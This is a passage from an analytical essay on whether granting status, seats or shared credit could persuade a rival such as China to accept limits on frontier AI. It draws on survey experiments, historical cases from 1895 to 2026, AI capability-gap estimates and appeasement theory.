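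Publicity can also make the other side less willing to compromise. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, Chubb (2024) presented a hypothetical crisis to 799 international affairs experts in the United States, Britain, Australia and six Asian countries. When the scenario introduced Chinese publicity, the experts were more likely to shift towards approving a military response and standing firm against economic punishment than towards compromise. While the crisis was still private, American experts were the most confident that China would back down.

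Asking each public to imagine the other's point of view can backfire. Parallel experiments in China and the United States, summarised by the University of Hong Kong, found that this can happen when people feel that their identity or goals are under threat.

### Officials who feared losing status

For *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015), Renshon recruited 77 participants in a Harvard programme for senior officials and military officers. Many of the officers were at about the rank of colonel. He also recruited 64 people from the Boston area of similar age, sex and education. He randomly assigned each person to write about a way they might lose standing among colleagues, a way they might gain it, or an ordinary day at work.

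They then played the Island Game. Each player began with half of an island and 100 soldiers worth ten cents apiece. In each turn, the player could stop and cash in the remaining soldiers or spend up to 15 of them trying to take more land. Capturing the whole island would have paid $200, but nobody did, because Renshon had set the odds so that every player lost land in every round. The sensible choice was to stop early, and the number of soldiers spent measured how much a player would keep investing in a losing effort.

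Writing essays about losing status made people feel lower in status and value it more. They also spent more in the game on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Renshon found a clear pattern only after accounting for how much power people had at work. Under the threat of losing status, people with little power wasted considerably more money, but people with a lot of power did not. Power made no detectable difference in the other conditions.

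Renshon describes this as strong evidence that the fear of losing status harms judgement. That seems too strong, because the experiment had 141 people in six groups, about 24 in each, and its main effect was not significant. The interaction with power appeared under four measures, but these overlapped and came from the same people. Renshon's book chapter of the same name adds a second experiment, in which subjects made a hypothetical investment.

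If the result is right, an AI leader should worry more about offending rivals whose leaders think their country is weak or declining than rivals on the way up. Renshon suggests that leaders of a rising country will be less sensitive to slights, and that this may explain why China sometimes refrains from claiming all the status it could. Leaders who think their country is weak or declining would be more likely to keep investing in a race they are losing. But experience of power does not generally protect people from this mistake, since in separate experiments incumbent politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were more prone than other citizens to keep investing in a failing course.

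The essays were also about the writer's own position at work. Renshon assumes that leaders feel a threat to their country's status much as they feel a threat to their own. Ward rejects this step from individuals to states.

Renshon paid the Boston residents five dollars for turning up but did not pay the officials, because his team had been advised that such a small sum would insult them and keep them away. Nobody tested this advice, which assumes that offering a small gift can be worse than offering nothing.

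### From respondents to governments

A student in Sydney who rejected an offer of two points gave up one Australian dollar. Experimenters disagree about whether people refuse as readily when more is at stake. Güney and Newell cite work in which the usual pattern held for large sums, while the encyclopedia entry *Ultimatum game* cites a study by Andersen and colleagues in which people rejected fewer unfair offers as the sum grew. If the second finding holds for states, a big enough AI offer would overcome most resentment about fairness. But status would also matter more in an agreement about the most important technology of the day, and no laboratory can reproduce stakes that high in both material gain and status.

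A survey respondent who demands toughness towards Japan will not have to fight, and has read a few sentences about the crisis instead of living through weeks of news that the government can censor. Governments also need not follow public opinion, and the people who make the decisions may think differently from the public. In five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites, Weiss found that attitudes were more hawkish than dovish, and that elites and internet users were the more hawkish groups. In Renshon's study, by contrast, the threat to status affected officials less than the other participants.

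Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise their government, even anonymously. If everyone is equally cautious, overall approval will look too high, but differences between randomly assigned groups can still be informative. A more serious problem is that some treatments sound like official policy. China's peaceful identity is a standard theme of its diplomacy, so respondents who read about it may have recognised the answer the authorities wanted, in which case the result measures deference as well as persuasion. Deference would be just as useful to a government that wants to accept an unpopular agreement, though it might not last if other leaders began to attack the agreement.

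### Which instruments have support

Face-saving framing has the most direct experimental support, from Quek and Johnston's work and from Weiss and Dafoe's. But in both, the government was explaining restraint in a territorial dispute, and accepting limits on a national AI programme might be harder to explain. The success of UN mediation gives some indirect support to using a neutral institution, but does not show that a permanent seat in one would help, because the mediator in the scenario made no decisions about China's future conduct.

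None of these experiments tested co-governance seats, weighted voting or shared credit. Renshon's comes closest to testing whether an increase in standing matters. People who wrote about gaining status did not feel significantly higher in status than people who wrote about an ordinary day, but those who wrote about losing it felt significantly lower. Writing a short essay is a weak substitute for gaining a seat at a summit, but the asymmetry suggests that avoiding an insult may matter more than conferring an honour.

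An experiment on governing-board seats would be fairly easy to design. Respondents, ideally officials, could read versions of an AI agreement that offer the same computing power and set the same limits on development, and differ only in whether their country has a vote on the board. The vote would have to cover something of no material value, such as who chairs the meetings. If it covered the supply of chips, respondents might want it to make the supply safer, and researchers could not separate standing from security, which is also the problem with the historical cases.

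## What the cases share, where they differ, and the objections

Comparing the historical cases can show which circumstances tended to accompany success, but not whether they caused it, since nobody can rerun the naval talks of 1921 with a less respectful American delegation. The table lists the main attempts to grant, share or withhold status. Its last column gives the best explanation, other than status, for each outcome.

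| Case | Instrument | Material benefit | Standing granted | Outcome | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States, 1895–1906 | arbitration, a revised treaty, naval withdrawal | a canal, most of the disputed Alaskan coast | a recognised say over the Americas | lasting peace | Britain was overstretched |
| Britain and Germany, 1898–1912 | colonial deals, then talks about the fleet | Samoa, a secret deal on Portuguese colonies | little | talks failed, war in 1914 | the German fleet threatened Britain |
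| Japan, 1919–1936 | League seat and naval ratio, but no equality clause | an affordable fleet, limits on American and British bases | a permanent Council seat, third place at sea | complied, then left | the depression and the army's aims in China |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | joint ownership of atomic plants | civil atomic technology | membership without a veto | Soviet Union built its own bomb | Stalin wanted a bomb anyway |
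| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | reserved seat on the board | little | a place among the five leading members | Soviet Union joined | the agency left Soviet weapons alone |
| Intelsat, 1964 | weighted votes | satellite links, shared inventions | 0.5 per cent of the votes | Soviet Union declined | it had little international traffic |
| Smallpox and Apollo–Soyuz | shared credit | an end to smallpox, a docking system | public equality | both succeeded, the rivalry continued | cooperation cost each side little |
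| Russia, 1991–2014 | seats in the G8 and NATO councils | some joint projects | a place at great-power summits | cooperation, then the seizure of Crimea | Russia wanted control over its neighbours |
| AI chips for China, 2025–2026 | licensed sales | scarce computing power | none, and an insult | Beijing kept most chips out | China was protecting its chipmakers |
| US-China AI talks, 2026 | a dialogue and respectful wording | warnings of AI incidents | treatment as the only other AI power | talks, but no limits on AI | the promises cost little |

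In most of the successful cases, the rival gave up very little. The United States dropped none of its ambitions in return for Britain's concessions, the Soviet Union kept its bombs when it joined the atomic energy agency, and neither superpower lost anything by ending smallpox. Three times a leading power asked a rival to restrain its most important strategic programme: the German fleet in 1912, the Japanese fleet in 1922 and the Soviet bomb in 1946. Only Japan agreed. An AI leader that wants a rival to slow its frontier development would be making the same kind of request, so the Washington naval treaty is a closer parallel than Venezuela or Apollo–Soyuz. That parallel is only partly encouraging, because Japan abandoned the limits after about fourteen years.

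### Conditions that might explain success

A grant of standing might work better when it brings a right the recipient can use. The United States could fortify its canal, and Japanese diplomats helped settle European border disputes from their League seat, whereas Russia joined the G8 but was never admitted to the finance ministers' meetings. But shared credit for eradicating smallpox brought no rights, and neither side minded. Usable rights probably matter mainly when the leader wants a major concession in return.

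A rival may also discount recognition that the leader can take back. Britain signed away its canal rights by treaty and withdrew its garrisons from Canada, which would have been hard to undo. Congress ended Japan's informal immigration agreement with a single act, and Washington reversed its ban on the H20 chip within months. Leaders like to keep such grants revocable so they can threaten to withdraw them, but the risk of losing its G8 seat did not keep Russia out of Crimea. Permanent rights can also obstruct later agreements. The Soviet Union's Security Council veto was already an obstacle when Baruch proposed to restrict it, less than a year after the Soviets gained it.

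Timing looks more important. European governments could not build their own satellite network in 1964 and joined Intelsat on unequal terms, while the Soviet Union could build one and stayed out. Stalin's bomb programme was already ten months old when Baruch presented his plan. China still opened its development bank a month after Congress passed the IMF reform. Japan is an awkward case because it already had a large navy in 1922, though it lacked the money to win a building race. It is therefore useful to ask how well a rival expects to do alone. Moscow joined the atomic energy agency even though it had tested its first bomb eight years earlier, because membership did not require it to give up its own nuclear programme.

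Legislatures and allies blocked or undid many of the offers. Australia fought the equality clause in 1919. Congress barred Japanese immigrants in 1924, restricted atomic information in 1946 and held up China's IMF votes for five years. Intelsat's first agreement went more smoothly, perhaps because Congress had legislated before the negotiations began. Britain's concession over Alaska succeeded despite Canada's strong objections because Canada had no veto. An offer's success seems to depend more on whether objectors can block it than on whether everyone approves.

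A shared danger helped rivals cooperate against smallpox, and after September 2001 it helped Russia obtain an equal seat in a new NATO council. It was not enough in 1946, when both superpowers had reason to fear an atomic war. Smallpox was probably different because eradicating it gave neither side an advantage over the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds a similar problem in a series of games between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the basic game settles on mutual sabotage, and adding powerful new weapons or the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes matters worse. Cooperation starts to look possible when the games include dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse of AI or systems that pursue the wrong goals.

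Shared identity has a weaker record. In the round table by Wohlforth and colleagues, the political scientist Anne Clunan points out that people are more tolerant of outsiders with whom they share some other group. Britain could see the United States as a rival power and also as a fellow Anglo-Saxon country, whereas Japan was an outsider on both counts. Her point fits the refusal of the equality clause better than it fits Britain's 1902 alliance with Japan.

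None of these six conditions was present in every success and absent from every failure. The successes differ from the failures more consistently in how much the leader asked the rival to give up and in the rival's prospects without a deal.

### A leader that may be pulling ahead

Britain conceded to the United States while its own relative power was falling. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, thinks a shortage of forces was probably decisive. At its height the Boer War tied down 300,000 British troops, and the government wanted to keep the rest for its more serious rivals, France and Russia. An AI leader may be in the opposite position. If its lead is growing, it has little need to concede anything, and it is asking the rival to accept falling further behind.

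How far China trails the United States in AI depends on the test. Most comparisons set the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, against the best closed ones. This is a rough proxy for the national gap, because the leading open models are mostly Chinese and the leading closed ones American. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo, an open model from the American company Amazon, was 177. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months.

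The gap is wider in some fields that worry security officials. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at the lower end of that range. *How far behind are open models* reports a lag of eight to ten months on private tests, compared with four to six on public ones, which developers can prepare for. Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* judges that the American lead in coding agents is large and does not seem to be closing, partly because chip shortages slow each round of improvement in China.

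Other figures show China catching up. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 per cent. All these comparisons cover models that outsiders can test, so they would miss a stronger model that a laboratory kept private.

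Even a steady lag can mean a growing gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and estimates that open models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can, and the difference in length grows as both improve.

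| | Closed model | Open model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 hours | 7 hours | 5 hours |
| 5.5 months later, with the same lag | 24 hours | 14 hours | 10 hours |

The difference in what the two models can do has doubled, though the open model is no further behind in time. Mozilla also finds that open models are improving faster, and that their task length doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. The same measurements can therefore support a forecast that the gap will widen or that it will close.

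Whether China is catching up or falling behind determines who wants a deal. If it is catching up, the United States is in something like Britain's position and has reason to settle early, but China has reason to wait for better terms. If the gap is widening, China may want a settlement while the United States sees little need for one, and Beijing would have to trust a partner that was becoming harder to punish. The same difficulty appears in Stafford and Trager's model of technology sharing, where deals survive only when the gap is neither too small nor too large.

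A large lead in AI might matter less than either government fears. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that building AGI first would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. In a collection edited for RAND and Perry World House, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another. If he is right, a rival with nuclear weapons can be well behind in AI without being disarmed. But Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, even if they are wrong. He lists technology sharing among the rewards that could make a lagging state prefer the status quo to an attack.

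China may also care less about this race than Americans do. Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to spread through manufacturing, health care and public services, and that AGI is not their goal. A government with those aims could more easily accept second place at the frontier if it could still get useful models and chips. CNAS is less certain and thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. It advises Washington to talk to China about AI while keeping American technology from helping Chinese AI development. China would then get little beyond dialogue, much as Russia did from Western governments.

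### Whether concessions invite more demands

The usual argument against conciliating a rival is the example of Munich, where in 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Within a year Hitler had occupied Prague and invaded Poland. By analogy, a rival that gains a seat on an AI board will next demand AI chips, and then larger concessions.

Stephen Rock replies in *Appeasement in International Politics* (2000) that many dissatisfied states want only limited changes, so satisfying them need not lead them to demand more. According to a review by Schmidt, Rock counts two successes among his five cases: Britain's concessions to the United States, and American policy towards North Korea. He counts two failures, with Nazi Germany and with Iraq before it invaded Kuwait, and places the wartime concessions to the Soviet Union in between. Another reviewer,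 Cortright, says the North Korean case is the 1994 agreement, which was supposed to use incentives to contain the country's nuclear programme. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, so the five cases now look more like one clear success than two.

Rock's account of when concessions work is more useful than his tally. In a passage reproduced by Perlego, he argues that concessions are less likely to bring further demands when the recipient has strong reasons to stay on good terms. An AI leader could supply such a reason by spreading benefits over many years, so that a rival would risk losing the remaining benefits if it made new demands.

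Treisman answers a different part of the Munich argument, the fear that yielding to one challenger encourages the others. In the standard models, a state faces two challengers in turn, and neither challenger knows whether the state is strong. Suppose each dispute is worth 10 and the state loses 4 by fighting. If a weak state gives way to the first challenger, it reveals its weakness, so the second attacks and the state ends up with nothing. If it fights the first, it gains nothing from that dispute and loses 4, but it deters the second and keeps 10, for a total of 6.

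Treisman adds limited resources to the model. If fighting the first challenger exhausts the state, the second attacks anyway, and the state ends up 4 worse off than when it started. If it yields to the first, it keeps enough strength to deter the second and ends up with 10. When even a strong state would do this, yielding is not evidence of weakness. Britain's retreat over Venezuela in 1896 did not embolden France, which backed down at Fashoda two years later. Spain under Philip IV fought on several fronts to protect its reputation. Its war in Italy diverted money from the Netherlands, where funding fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30, and the Dutch attacked harder. Treisman says these cases illustrate the model but do not test it.

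The argument applies to an AI leader only if the leader faces several serious challengers, and at present the United States has one main rival in AI. Treisman quotes Machiavelli's warning that yielding to a threat brings more demands when a state has a single enemy. For the case of a single challenger, Treisman cites the political scientist Robert Powell, who argues that a declining state can use small concessions to learn whether its rival's aims are limited, but will have to fight later from a weaker position if they are not. A leader whose advantage is growing does not weaken its position by waiting, so it can experiment with small concessions.

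A benefit offer also differs from Munich because it asks for something in return. *The Study of Appeasement in International Relations* divides the research into three approaches and considers the one that treats appeasement as an exchange the most promising and least developed. Walt (2024), in *Appeasement Is Underrated*, objects to using Munich as a reason to reject diplomacy. It also matters what the leader gives up. Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications to Germany, which made the next demand harder to resist, whereas a seat at a meeting gives a rival no weapons. But words can set precedents, as American officials discovered when "mutual respect" came to include China's claim to Taiwan.

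### Scarce rank, cheap talk, allies and voters

Recognition may be impossible to share if the rival wants first place. Ward argues in the round table that status is often indivisible, so the usual compromise of splitting the difference fails. Membership is easier to share, but some Chinese writers would reject that too. Ward quotes Liu Mingfu, whose book *The China Dream* has reportedly influenced Xi Jinping. Liu complains that promoting China to "copilot" would only help America remain the pilot. A joint institution for AI safety could provoke the same complaint.

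Liu does not speak for everyone who influences Chinese policy. Ward follows a classification by David Shambaugh and Ren Xiao that separates "Nativists", who dwell on past humiliation, from "Globalists", who are more interested in the material gains from cooperation. Xiaoyu Pu, another contributor, adds that Beijing sometimes worries about receiving too much recognition, because a great power has to take on more of the world's burdens. He sees little conflict between China's global projects and American interests. Ward answers that China's claim to lead East Asia does conflict with the American role there, and that a quarrel over the region could spoil cooperation on everything else. Limiting an agreement to AI would not protect it from such a quarrel.

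Other critics say that recognition without power is worthless. Russia's experience supports them, since it received seats in several forums but could not stop any NATO policy it disliked. But granting recognition often creates serious political difficulties for the leader, and a phrase that angers the leader's own supporters is more believable than one that nobody notices. The Obama administration dropped "great power relations" partly because it alarmed Japan and other allies, and Congress refused China a modest number of IMF votes for five years.

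The critics therefore cannot all be right about the same concession, because if allies and voters object to the words, they must be worth something to the rival and so are not empty. The leader has to find recognition that is politically difficult enough to be credible but not so difficult that it collapses at home, and nothing in the historical record shows how wide that range is.

Allies can lose standing even when they lose nothing else. In the passage Treisman quotes, Machiavelli warns that supporters cool toward a ruler who yields. Canada lost out when Britain sought the friendship of the United States, and Japan feared the same when the United States sought China's. The best reply is that AI governance need not involve anyone's territory. If China joined a body that compares safety tests, Japan would lose no islands and could join too, though its relative standing might fall. In *Great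 power accommodation and the processes of international politics*, McLauchlin (2016) argues that accommodation depends on how several powers bargain over particular conflicts of interest, and that the structure of the international order does not determine the result in advance. On that view, a leader should negotiate with its allies over what they will receive before making its rival an offer. That takes time, and allies who know they are needed may ask for a great deal.

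The evidence on voters is thin. British governments retreated across the Americas for a decade without much punishment at home. Popular talk of kinship helped them, but no American president could talk that way about China. American legislators have been much less forgiving, as Japan found in 1924, and boasting does not reliably protect a leader from their criticism, as Lutnick found. A government could instead argue that a shared body makes its own citizens safer. Whether voters would accept that probably depends on how much they fear AI and how much they fear the rival, and none of the cases tests the two fears together.

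### Whether the evidence is really about status

Security can explain much of what scholars attribute to status. Kanti Bajpai shows in the round table that many Chinese policies fit both explanations. China may be building aircraft carriers to protect itself or to look like a great power. Xi may have proposed a "new type of great power relations" to calm military tensions or to claim equality with the United States. Status also helps a state get other things, which makes the two motives even harder to separate.

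Ward replies that material interests alone cannot explain why a rising power would try to overthrow an order under which it is prospering. The attempt is expensive and may end in disaster, so a government that cared only about wealth and safety would usually push for reform and wait. This is a good argument about Japan in the 1930s, but it is weaker where the behaviour was prudent. Stalin's refusal to give up his bomb programme and China's support for its own chipmakers both made sense on material grounds.

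Marina Duque's work on embassies, which PRIO describes, offers a different kind of partial answer. If a state's standing often fails to match its resources, status is different from power. But that does not show that governments act on status. MacDonald and Parent add that scholars' explanations of how status affects policy are promising but often in tension.

Clunan raises an objection that applies more directly to an AI leader, arguing that a country's sense of its own standing depends mostly on whether its leaders can convince people at home that they are living up to it. In her account, Russia turned away from cooperation in the mid-1990s more because former moderates thought their own government was failing to act like a great power than because of how the United States treated Russia. Ward disputes this and, citing research, argues that NATO's interventions in the Balkans pushed Moscow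 towards confrontation. If Clunan is right, a foreign government can do little to change how a rival feels about its own standing, however carefully it words the offer.

The leader does not always need to know whether a rival wants rank or protection. A veto over the use of a shared system gives the rival both, so it could work in either case. The distinction matters when an offer supplies only one, such as a respectful title or an anonymous payment.

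The choice of cases is a further weakness. Bajpai notes that Ward studied five rising powers, while the political scientist Graham Allison lists sixteen power transitions since the late fifteenth century, and that Ward says little about why he left most of the others out. The definition of accommodation can also bias the findings. Mehmetcik (2016), in the review *Accommodating Rising Powers*, says that T. V. Paul's edited volume on rising powers defines accommodation partly as a large reduction in hostility, and finds this definition vague. A policy that failed to reduce hostility would then not count as accommodation, so accommodation would look more successful than it was.

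The ten cases in the table are a biased sample. The United States was the leading power, or one of them, in eight, and Moscow was the rival in five, so the cases are far from independent. Scholars and journalists also write about status when somebody complains of an insult or celebrates an honour, but few write about a government that quietly accepts an inferior position because the money is good. There is also little record of offers that a leading power considered but never made because it expected a refusal. A study that began with a full list of technology-sharing proposals between rivals might find that most governments take the benefits and care little about status.
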